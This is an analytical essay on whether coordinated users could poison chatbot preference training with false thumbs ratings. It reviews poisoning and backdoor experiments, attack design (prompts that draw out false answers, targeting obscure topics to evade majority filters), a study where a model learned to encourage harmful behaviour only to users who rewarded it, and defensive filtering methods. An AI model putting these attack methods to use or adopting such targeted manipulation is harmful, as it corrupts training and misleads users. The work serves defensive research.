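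A new dispute began in September, when users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that sent sensitive or emotional messages to models it considered better suited to them (Willison, 2025). Someone who had picked GPT‑4o could therefore get an answer from GPT‑5 and give it a thumbs-down for that reason. The rating would be a sincere complaint about the service, so it would be misleading to treat it as a judgment of the answer.

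In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o for good on February 13. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day, and estimates that share at about 100,000 people. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead. If OpenAI based its decision on usage, the protesters would have needed roughly another 100,000 daily users to raise the share to 0.2%.

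*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the movement, covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 11% of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about collective action, which Wu defines as including petitions, coordinated actions, calls to take part, and efforts to keep the issue visible. The definition doesn't list ratings, though "coordinated actions" could cover them.

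There is no good evidence that the protesters organized mass thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, or that any such ratings affected a model. But the available studies aren't well suited to finding out. Wu sorted posts by topic with the help of a language model, left out replies and reposts, and published totals without quoting individual posts. A few calls to click thumbs-down could easily go unnoticed in those totals, and plans made in private groups would not be counted.

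In one report of mass downvoting, The Decoder describes angry users confronting OpenAI on Reddit, where the company said some of its replies might have been hidden because so many people had downvoted them. The votes show that some of these users were willing to use a voting button as a protest, but not that they tried to influence a chatbot's training.

It is also unclear what a simple thumbs-down campaign would achieve. Suppose 70% of honest raters approve of one type of answer and 60% approve of another. If protesters make up a fifth of all raters and reject everything, the approval rates fall to 56% and 48%. Users would appear much less happy, which might worry the company or affect a launch decision. But the first type of answer still leads, so training the model toward the better-rated answers would teach it much the same thing as before.

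To change the model's behavior, the protesters would have to rate selectively, for example by rewarding warm answers and rejecting cooler ones. Many of them would have done that anyway because they preferred warm answers. If they agreed to do it together, the campaign would count as brigading only to the extent that it changed how they rated, and the developer can't tell from the clicks how much it did.

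The supporters would probably have been too few to change ChatGPT's general style. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study equal about one for every 80,000 weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. The comparison is rough because many supporters never posted and most users probably rate few or no answers. A group of that size might have much more influence on a narrow subject that hardly anyone else rates, where poisoning experiments suggest that a small number of false ratings can sometimes be enough.

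### Why outsiders could hardly detect a campaign

To confirm that brigading had changed a chatbot, someone would have to show that a group sent false ratings, that the developer trained on them, and that the model would have behaved differently without those ratings. Outsiders might be able to show the first if the group organized in public, as Tay's trolls did. Showing the other two requires records that only the developer has.

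Anyone can see a surge of one-star reviews in an app store. Ratings in ChatGPT have no public count, and users can't tell whether the ratings they submit are used in training. Even a participant with screenshots could prove only that a campaign took place, not that its ratings reached training.

Comparing the model before and after a campaign doesn't solve the problem either. If a campaign raised the chance of a particular false answer from 1% to 3%, an investigator would need roughly 770 answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting the change. That is affordable, but the investigator would have to know which false answer to look for and still have access to the old version. OpenAI gave programmers access to the version of GPT‑4o used in ChatGPT, but only under a name that always pointed to the latest version, and it removed that access in February 2026. According to Wu, the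 most recent fixed copy OpenAI offers dates from November 2024, so outsiders can no longer test most of what changed in the model's last year.

A difference between two versions wouldn't reveal its cause in any case, because a typical update changes many things at once. In April 2025, even with full access to its own data, OpenAI could say only that ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy. A developer could get better evidence by retraining the model without the suspicious ratings, but this is expensive, and the developer first has to suspect the right accounts.

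The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. It is somewhat better evidence that no campaign has changed a major chatbot in a way ordinary users would notice, since users complained about the sycophantic GPT‑4o within days. A developer that caught a smaller attempt would also have some reason to keep it quiet. Bursztein advises companies to give attackers as little information as possible about how their systems respond, and the next group would learn quite a lot from an announcement that a campaign had failed or nearly worked.

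## How few false ratings can change a model: the experiments

Researchers can imitate a company's training on a small scale. They train an open model on a mix of false and honest ratings, then question it. The experiments closest to what an ordinary user could do come from Hillel and colleagues, who first posted them in July 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026. About 200 false ratings changed many of their model's answers to two-option questions about false facts, but the effect mostly disappeared when they asked about the same facts in open-ended questions.

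### What the attacker controls

Most earlier experiments gave the attacker more control than a chatbot user has. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes two common types of attack: flipping ratings already in the dataset, and adding new answers with ratings attached. A chatbot user can't flip other people's ratings and can add only answers that the model itself has produced.

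Hillel and colleagues argue that the attacker's prompt should therefore resemble the question other users will ask, so that the training carries over. It should also draw out the false answer reasonably often, or there will be nothing to reward, but not every time, because of the mathematics of training.

Prompts like this are easy to write. When Hillel and colleagues asked GPT‑5 to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, it gave the false one in 43% of 150 answers. Two smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it in 47% and 68% of answers. The GPT‑5 result shows that a strong commercial model will follow such a prompt, but nobody trained GPT‑5 on the ratings.

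### What one upvote does

The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it partly because companies can collect such ratings more cheaply than comparisons between answers. Like other training methods, it adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

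KTO loss = average over rated answers of 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*₀))

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Then *r* = log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)], which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The rating *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The baseline *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the model's own answers to the prompt, and measures how far the model has drifted overall. The constant β, usually around 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off as *r* changes. The logistic function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The full version of KTO can weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down differently, but by default they count equally.

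Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so *r* and *z*₀ are both 0 and every rated answer has a loss of 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of an upvoted answer while *z*₀ stays near 0, *r* becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to about 0.483. The loss initially falls at a rate of β/4, or 0.025, per unit increase in *r*.

Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives the false one with probability *p*. Training adjusts the log-odds of the false answer, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. One upvote on that answer raises its log-odds by 0.025 × (1 − *p*) times the step size, which the developer chooses. With a step size of 10, large enough to make the effect visible, an upvote raises the probability of the false answer from 50% to about 53%, or from 1% to about 1.3%. If the model already gives the false answer 99% of the time, the upvote has almost no effect.

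An upvote on an answer the model gives 1% of the time moves the log-odds about twice as far as an upvote on one it gives 50% of the time. But the attacker can upvote the false answer only when it appears, which happens about once in 100 tries at 1% and 50 times at 50%. The expected effect of each prompt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the false answer. The effect is largest when the model gives the two answers equally often, and about 25 times smaller when *p* is 1% or 99%. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the effect.

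Hillel and colleagues also point out that KTO's loss is steepest when *r* is near zero. But at the start of training *r* is zero for every answer, so this doesn't explain why some prompts work better than others.

The calculation covers only the prompt the attacker used. No simple formula gives the size of the effect on similar prompts from other users. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that it is hard to predict how flipping even one rating will change the trained model.

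Hillel and colleagues repeated one experiment with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for comparisons between two answers to the same prompt:

DPO loss = average over pairs of −log σ(β × (*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values of *r* for the preferred and rejected answers. The loss for each pair starts at log 2, or about 0.69. In the two-answer example, with β again at 0.1, one false preference raises the log-odds of the false answer by 0.05 times the step size, whatever *p* is. An attacker can still collect both answers more easily if the model often gives each of them, but this doesn't increase the effect of each comparison.

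The two methods also respond differently to feedback that conflicts with what the model has learned so far. DPO changes the model most on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. KTO's update shrinks to almost nothing as *r* moves far from the baseline in either direction, so an upvote has little effect on an answer that training has already made much less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps KTO avoid learning from mislabeled examples. It would offer little protection on a subject that only the attacker rates, because no other feedback would make the false answer less likely.

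### False facts and insecure code

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion parameters. They usually trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. A script assembled the attacker's examples, with upvotes on the false answers and downvotes on the true ones, so the experiments didn't involve live users.

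Some of the false ratings promoted claims that an invented animal existed, with made-up details such as its number of tails. Others promoted false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500. The rest promoted code that connected to a website without checking its security certificate, which could let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues then tested the model with two-option questions and with open-ended ones, where GPT‑4o judged whether the answer was poisoned.

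| What the ratings promoted | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Almost never, except with very large numbers of false ratings |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Almost never, except with very large numbers of false ratings |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, using DPO | 11% | 5% |

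The model chose the invented animal 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts had also included the question used in the test, and 51% of the time when they hadn't. In all of these experiments, scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks wouldn't notice the attack.

The two-option results are less dramatic than they look, because guessing would produce the false option half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% shows that the model went from almost always rejecting the animal to choosing it about as often as chance, which is a real change but not quite belief. The 65% and 80.7% results are stronger evidence that the model had come to favor the false claim.

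In the financial experiment, the model already chose the false news 34% of the time before the attack, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to make things up. They consider their result conservative because the attack had to work against this noise. One could equally argue that a model is easier to sway when it is already unsure.

The test also resembles the training. For the false facts, the attacker's prompts gave the model two statements and told it to reply with one of them, and the two-option questions do much the same. Some of what the model learned may have been which sentence to pick from a pair, rather than what to tell someone who simply asks about the animal.

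### When the question is open-ended

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, so the open-ended results matter more for real users. For the invented animal and the financial news, Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, of which the attacker supplied 10%, 30% or 40%. The model went back to its original answers in these settings, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were false.

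They got a partial effect only in preliminary experiments with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where 16% of the open-ended answers were false. They infer that enough poisoned examples would eventually override what the model had learned before. That may be true, but a single user probably couldn't supply 5,000 ratings that make up half of all the feedback.

Preference tuning itself can teach a model false facts. In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues let the attacker put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. The main obstacle for an ordinary user therefore seems to be that they must coax out the false answer with an artificial prompt, and what the model learns from it doesn't transfer well to normal questions.

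Insecure code did transfer, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. Programmers sometimes switch off certificate checks, so the model had probably seen plenty of code like this. The attacker's prompts also included an ordinary request for code, and the model answered with a complete program, much as it would for any other user. If this pattern holds more widely, poisoned ratings may pose a greater risk of teaching models bad habits than false facts.

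The results for two-option and open-ended questions are harder to compare because the training settings differed. For the two-option tests, Hillel and colleagues went through the data once with a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.0001. For the open-ended tests, they went through it three times at one-fifth that rate, to keep the model from breaking down. Gentler training may therefore explain some of the difference in results. Both rates are also well above the 0.000005 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO, and a developer who used that rate would probably see less change from the same number of false ratings.

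DPO produced a much weaker effect, with a figure of 11%, far below 51% or 65% and not far above the original 5%. Hillel and colleagues' wording leaves it slightly unclear whether 11% is the new rate or the increase, but the effect is small either way. They nevertheless call the DPO results comparable to KTO's and conclude that the vulnerability isn't specific to one method. The experiment suggests that poisoned feedback can have some effect under DPO, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could rely on it.

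DPO is still vulnerable to poisoned preference data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports poisoning 8% of the preference data for a model that handles both images and text, which then gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time on one task. The effect lasted through five rounds of training on the same data. The attack changed the preference pairs directly, whereas a chatbot user can influence the data only through the model's answers. Its success suggests that the small effects in the DPO experiment by Hillel and colleagues came more from their setup than from any general resistance to poisoning.

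None of this work tested a company's full training process. Hillel and colleagues trained on ratings alone, while OpenAI combined ratings with other reward signals in its April 2025 GPT‑4o update. Hillel and colleagues say that they can't evaluate companies' private safeguards and that they have contacted major providers about the attack.

### Does the number of false ratings matter, or their share?

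Suppose a developer trains on 10 million ratings. If an attacker has to supply 1% of them, that is 100,000 false ratings, which would take a large operation. If 100 false ratings are enough however many honest ones there are, a small group could submit them in an afternoon.

Hillel and colleagues concluded that an attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of two-option questions. Their explanation is that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the attack.

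Stronger evidence for this idea comes from poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a hidden behavior known as a backdoor. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. But 100 documents weren't enough.

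Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples required changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got a similar result with GPT‑3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They supplied all the training data themselves, so the experiment didn't test how OpenAI handles users' ratings.

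*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* covers attacks that use documents and written examples, not ratings. These attacks are easier because the attacker writes the whole text, including the bad answer, and because the model only has to learn an unusual response to an unusual phrase, whereas a false fact has to appear in answers to ordinary questions. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker also controls training examples, and 10 of them, or 1% of the training set, succeed 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. These results suggest how few examples a model may need to learn something, but they don't show how many thumbs-up ratings would have the same effect.

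An older experiment on ratings suggests the opposite. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here the form of preference tuning that scores answers with a second model, called a reward model. The attacker is one of the annotators whose comparisons the developer collects for training, and so has more access than an ordinary user. The attacker adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can get the finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests.

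To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr altered a public dataset of human preferences. Poisoning 0.5% of it, or 212 comparisons, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But changing the chatbot itself required poisoning about ten times as much, 5% of the data or roughly 2,100 comparisons. Using a reward model may therefore give a company some protection that was missing when Hillel and colleagues trained directly on ratings.

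Rando and Tramèr thought the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. They found that training twice on data that was 3% poisoned worked less well than training once on data that was 5% poisoned, even though the first involved more poisoned examples in total, counting repeats. This is fairly thin evidence, since repeating an example may affect a model less than adding a different one. The size of their dataset never changed, so in their other tests the number and the share rose together. Rando was later a core contributor to the work by Souly and colleagues, which varied the two separately and found that the number mattered more.

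Theory doesn't settle how few false ratings can change a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new examples may need many of them to mislead RLHF on a fixed dataset. It also cites newer attacks that flip a small, chosen set of existing ratings. Ordinary users can't flip other people's ratings, so the proof seems closer to their situation.

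The findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of false ratings depends on how much honest feedback competes directly with them. Hillel and colleagues took their clean data from a general dataset that presumably contained nothing about the invented animal, so the attacker supplied 10% of the data but practically all the feedback on that subject. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, the large increase was in harmless examples on other topics. They kept the number of refusals to harmful requests, which competed most directly with the backdoor, equal to the number of poisoned examples. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, by contrast, most of the clean comparisons rewarded safer answers to the kind of prompts the attacker was using.

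If this is right, a few hundred false ratings might be enough to change what a model says about an obscure company or a rarely used piece of software, but not about a subject that thousands of people rate every day. No experiment here tests this directly by keeping the number of false ratings constant while adding honest ratings on the same claim.

False ratings might not change a model's answer even when they are the majority on a subject. Ethayarajh and colleagues analyze what happens when raters disagree about two answers to the same prompt. Suppose 60% prefer the false answer and 40% the true one. With β at 0.1, their formula implies that DPO's ideal solution still favors the true answer if the original model was more than about 58 times as likely to give it. KTO instead pushes the model toward the majority's answer. An attacker who outnumbered honest raters on a narrow topic might therefore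 succeed against a model trained with KTO but fail against one trained with DPO.

A small group of users can also have a large effect even when no one is attacking the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background details and encouraged their harmful behavior, while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

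This fits the idea that false ratings compete only with honest ones about similar conversations. The other 98% of users disapproved of harmful encouragement, but their ratings mostly taught the model how to treat people like them. Adding general safety data to the training didn't weaken the effect much either, even when it made up 75% of the total. When 2% of users rated harmful encouragement highly, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

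The 2% figure doesn't mean that a group making up 2% of users could control a chatbot. The bad behavior appeared mainly with the users who rewarded it, whereas someone spreading a false claim wants other users to see it. Williams and colleagues also used language models in place of people, partly because testing real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult, and they deliberately made some of the ratings unrealistic.

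### What a group adds

The KTO and DPO losses don't depend on who gave a rating, so 200 ratings from one account would train the model the same way as one rating each from 200 accounts. The experiments by Hillel and colleagues don't include accounts, so they apply equally to a single attacker and a coordinated group.

A group can get more ratings into the training data than a single account can. If a developer uses at most five ratings from each account, 200 ratings would have to come from at least 40 accounts. If 200 people give one rating each, almost any limit on individual accounts would allow all 200 ratings. Each person would need to submit only two or three prompts to get the false answer, since the model gives it a little under half the time. One person with many accounts could do the same, but would have to create the accounts and make them look unrelated.

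A group's campaign is also harder to find by searching for copied text, because people naturally phrase things differently. The varied wording may even help the attack slightly. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of prompt wordings worked about 2.5% better than a single wording in open-ended tests, though it made no significant difference in two-option questions. Filters that look for accounts with similar rating patterns might still catch the group.

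Group size matters even more if the developer uses only some of the ratings. If it trains on one in every 100, getting 200 false ratings into the data would take about 20,000 clicks. That is a lot for one person, but only about three each for a group of 6,270, the number of accounts in Wu's study of the GPT‑4o protests. The developer's sampling rate could therefore matter as much as the number of false ratings needed to change the model.

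A persistent group might also be able to increase its influence with each update. In the two-answer example, rewarding an answer that appears 1% of the time has little effect because the group has so few chances to do it. If one update raises it to 5%, the group has five times as many chances before the next update. Williams and colleagues found something similar without a deliberate attack. They repeatedly collected ratings on a model's latest answers and trained it on those ratings. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds.

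Hillel and colleagues tested only one round, so it isn't clear whether a false fact would spread this way. Honest feedback might also wear it away between updates. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

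## Learning from users while discounting trolls

In the poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, every rating counted equally. A developer that knows which account each rating came from can give less weight to accounts whose ratings look wrong. But often the only evidence that a rating is wrong is that other people, or a model trained on their ratings, disagree with it. Filters that rely on this disagreement work fairly well against scattered trolls but much less well against a group that has agreed on how to rate.

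### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022, six years after Tay. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to keep improving the bot by training it on conversations with the public. Users could give any of its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, a menu asked whether the message was off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam, or bad for some other reason. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

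A safety classifier checked the users' messages and the bot's replies, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Meta also trained new versions in large batches and never updated the live bot, so the company had time to sort the feedback before training on it. A companion paper by Ju and colleagues, who included several of the bot's developers, addressed this sorting.

### Helpers, trolls and filters

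Ju and colleagues use the term "helper" for a user who correctly labels messages as safe or unsafe. Their standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time. They also simulate trolls who call everything safe, trolls who call everything unsafe, and "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize and mark them all as safe.

Their safety classifier learned from only 200 labels, about ten from each simulated user, and they tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled messages.

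Most of the filters begin with cross-validation. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and has it predict the labels in the remaining part. The developer repeats this for every part, then treats any user's label that disagrees with the model's prediction as suspect.

Per-example filtering removes or flips each suspect label without considering who gave it. Per-user filtering removes all of a user's data if too many of their labels are suspect. A combined filter first removes the worst users, then any suspect labels from the remaining users.

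A softer method, which Ju and colleagues call soft PURR, gives each label a score:

score = α × (model's agreement with this label) + (1 − α) × (average agreement with the user's other labels)

Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a 40% chance of being right. The label scores 65% if the user's other labels average 90%, and 30% if they average 20%. With a cutoff of 50%, the developer would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second. Another method, soft bootstrapping, keeps every label and trains the classifier toward a mixture of the user's label and its own prediction.

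| Treatment of the data | Error with helpers only | Error with 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Flip suspect labels | 6% | 23% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Remove suspect users, then suspect labels | 5% | 12% |
| Remove the trolls' examples with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% |

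Removing whole users worked poorly on its own, partly because it also discarded the fifth of their messages that trolls had labeled correctly. The combined filter removed 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolls. Wrongly removing examples is a problem with 200 labels and would matter less to a company with millions.

Against gaslight trolls, no filter reduced the error rate below the 21% measured without filtering. Soft bootstrapping matched that rate, and the other filters raised it to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labeled examples of such messages. A developer would face much the same problem if a group promoted a false claim on a subject that nobody else rates.

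### The filter on real ratings

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe Meta's use of public feedback. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, based on how many messages in each person's conversations a safety classifier flagged.

Much of the feedback from users in adversarial conversations still looked sincere. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the bot messages that these users had liked and 77% of those they hadn't rated, but half or fewer of those they had marked as off-topic, nonsensical or inappropriate. Someone who insults a chatbot doesn't necessarily lie when rating it, so a filter that discards ratings from rude users would lose a lot of useful feedback.

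Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on the public's 94,428 thumbs ratings, minus a share held back for testing. The model correctly classified messages as good or bad 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings too often differed from the model's predictions raised this accuracy to 82.0%. Training on only 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings to those labels gave 89.2%.

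The comparison somewhat favors the paid labels, because crowdworkers also labeled the test messages. The small gain from filtering is harder to interpret because, unlike in the simulation, nobody knew which users were trolls. The filter may have missed many false ratings, or there may have been few to find.

### Trolls who agree with each other

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, points out that cross-validation relies on many helpers who agree with each other. In a coordinated attack, trolls may outnumber the helpers and be just as consistent. He borrows a solution from educational testing, where several graders mark each essay and a statistical model estimates how each grader tends to mark.

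Latent class analysis sorts messages into two groups using only the pattern of labels. It estimates how often each user applies the label "safe" in each group, uses those estimates to sort the messages again, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one user labels 91% of group A and 14% of group B safe, while another does roughly the opposite. One of them is a troll, but it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

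Ilagan settles this by assuming that the larger group of messages is the safe one, since a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. The trolls' labels then become useful, because someone who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 95% of the time, once the developer knows to reverse their labels.

In simulations of the method, five of 50 users labeled each of 200 messages. When 90% of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, the method recovered the right labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the trolls instead labeled 95% of their messages at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote. Consistent trolls help the method because it can learn their habits, but random labels give it almost no agreement to learn from.

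A real group could defeat the method with less effort. It gives each user a fixed tendency, so it cannot represent someone who is honest about most things and lies about one. It also needs several people to rate the same message, and most chatbot users rate answers that only they have seen. The analysis has to drop any user who gives every message the same label, and it may become impossible if there are many such users.

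### When the majority is wrong

Suppose 100 people answer a question with two possible answers. Honest raters are right 90% of the time, and coordinated raters always give the wrong answer. With 30 coordinated raters, the 70 honest ones give about 63 right answers, so the majority is right. With 44 coordinated raters, the expected number of right answers is 50.4, and with 45 it is 49.5. On average, the majority is therefore right when less than about 44% of raters are coordinated.

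In general, if honest raters are right with probability *h*, the threshold for the coordinated share is 1 − 1/(2*h*). It falls quickly as questions get harder, to 29% when honest raters are right 70% of the time and 9% when they are right 55% of the time.

With 30 coordinated raters, a filter that removes everyone who disagrees with the majority removes all 30 along with the 7 honest people who made a mistake, and the remaining 63 are all right. With 50, it removes the 45 honest people who were right, leaving the 50 coordinated raters and 5 honest people who were mistaken, so the result looks like unanimous support for the wrong answer. Repeating the filter over many questions makes this worse, because the honest raters build up a record of dissent.

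Trolls made up half the users in the simulation by Ju and colleagues but did not cross this threshold. They mislabeled only 80% of their messages and the helpers made no mistakes, so 60% of all labels were still correct.

Past the threshold, the developer needs information from outside the crowd, such as Ilagan's assumption about the larger group or a set of questions answered by trusted staff. Accounts that are wrong about everything would quickly fail a check against the staff's answers.

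### A small group on a quiet subject

A group can outvote honest users on an answer without being a majority overall if it can choose which answers to rate. Suppose 1,000 accounts each rate 20 answers, and 20 of those accounts belong to a coordinated group. Only five honest accounts rate one answer about an obscure subject. All 20 coordinated accounts rate that answer falsely and rate everything else as honestly as they can.

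A filter that compares accounts with the majority won't catch a coordinated group that makes up 2% of the accounts but gives 80% of the ratings on its target. A typical honest account disagrees with the majority on about 2 of its 20 ratings, while a coordinated account disagrees on about 1.9 because its group is the majority on the target. Honest accounts that rated the target accurately disagree with that majority, so they look less reliable than the attackers.

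Checking every rating against the truth would not reliably distinguish coordinated accounts from honest ones. A coordinated account would average 2.9 errors in 20 ratings, but about a third of honest accounts would make three or more by chance. Cross-validation would catch the false ratings only if the rest of the data contradicted them, which is unlikely when few other people rate the subject.

It is unusual for 20 accounts to all give feedback on the same obscure subject, as they did in this attack. A developer could look for that pattern directly, much as Ramachandran and colleagues found hijacked email accounts by grouping those that behaved alike. But a news story can also lead many unconnected people to an obscure subject.

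### Newer methods for preference tuning

The early filters cleaned up labels for a small classifier. Since 2025, researchers have used similar ideas in the preference tuning of language models, so that the estimate of who is reliable improves as the model trains.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct. If the model currently gives a rater's preference probability *p* of being right, the method trusts the label with weight

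*w* = *p*η / [*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η)]

The rater's new reliability is the average weight of their labels, and the calculation repeats throughout training. Cao and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 people. An automated judge preferred the answers of Llama-3-8B trained this way to a reference model's 41.1% of the time, up from 36.7%, after correcting for length. In a separate test with artificial noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Cao and colleagues warn that the method could give more weight to the wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

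This helps with ordinary disagreement and carelessness, but it does little about the group in the last example. At the start of DPO training, *p* is 0.5 for every comparison, so *w* equals η. If a coordinated account has built up a reliability of 0.9, its one false label gets a weight of 0.9 and keeps four-fifths of the initial effect on training that it would have had without the method.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also estimate raters' reliability, and give more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. This improved most of their benchmark results, but if a coordinated group supplied all the ratings on a comparison, its ratings would look like a perfect consensus. Most of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labeled very little. Many users of a public chatbot probably also rate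 very little, and a developer can't easily tell an honest newcomer from a new troll account.

Other methods change the training formula without estimating anything about individual raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a correction for DPO when a known share ε of labels is reversed at random:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss with the given label) − ε × (loss with the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

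At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, and the labels carry no information. The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to be false. In the 1,000-account example, the group falsifies 20 of 20,000 ratings, or 0.1%. Correcting for that overall rate would barely affect the target, where 80% of the ratings are deliberately false.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method performed about as well as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. Across that range, a judge preferred its answers to those of an ordinary DPO model trained on clean labels in 53% to 55% of comparisons. The method gives suspect labels less weight instead of reversing them, because at most half of the labels it flags are wrong. The best filter by Ju and colleagues in 2022 was correct about as often, though the tasks differ too much for a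 direct comparison.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, deals with an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. Its method calculates how far reversing each label would shift training, which depends on how different the two answers are. It then removes the comparisons with the largest potential effect, without trying to identify which labels were reversed. A softer version keeps those comparisons at reduced weight.

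In the main test, the attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels. When the attack targeted the most influential comparisons, removal reduced the divergence between the model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attack that steered the model toward a chosen behavior. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding removal lowered it to 0.118.

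Unlike the 2022 filters, the defense has mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees cover only a simple class of models and require the developer to know the maximum number of false labels. When an attack is small, discarding good data can do more harm than the attack, which is a serious limitation if a real group of attackers supplies well under 1% of the ratings.

Discarding raters also has a drawback when nobody is attacking, because the developer's choice of filter can determine what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A disciplined group of attackers might also pass a consistency test more easily than honest people who are unsure.

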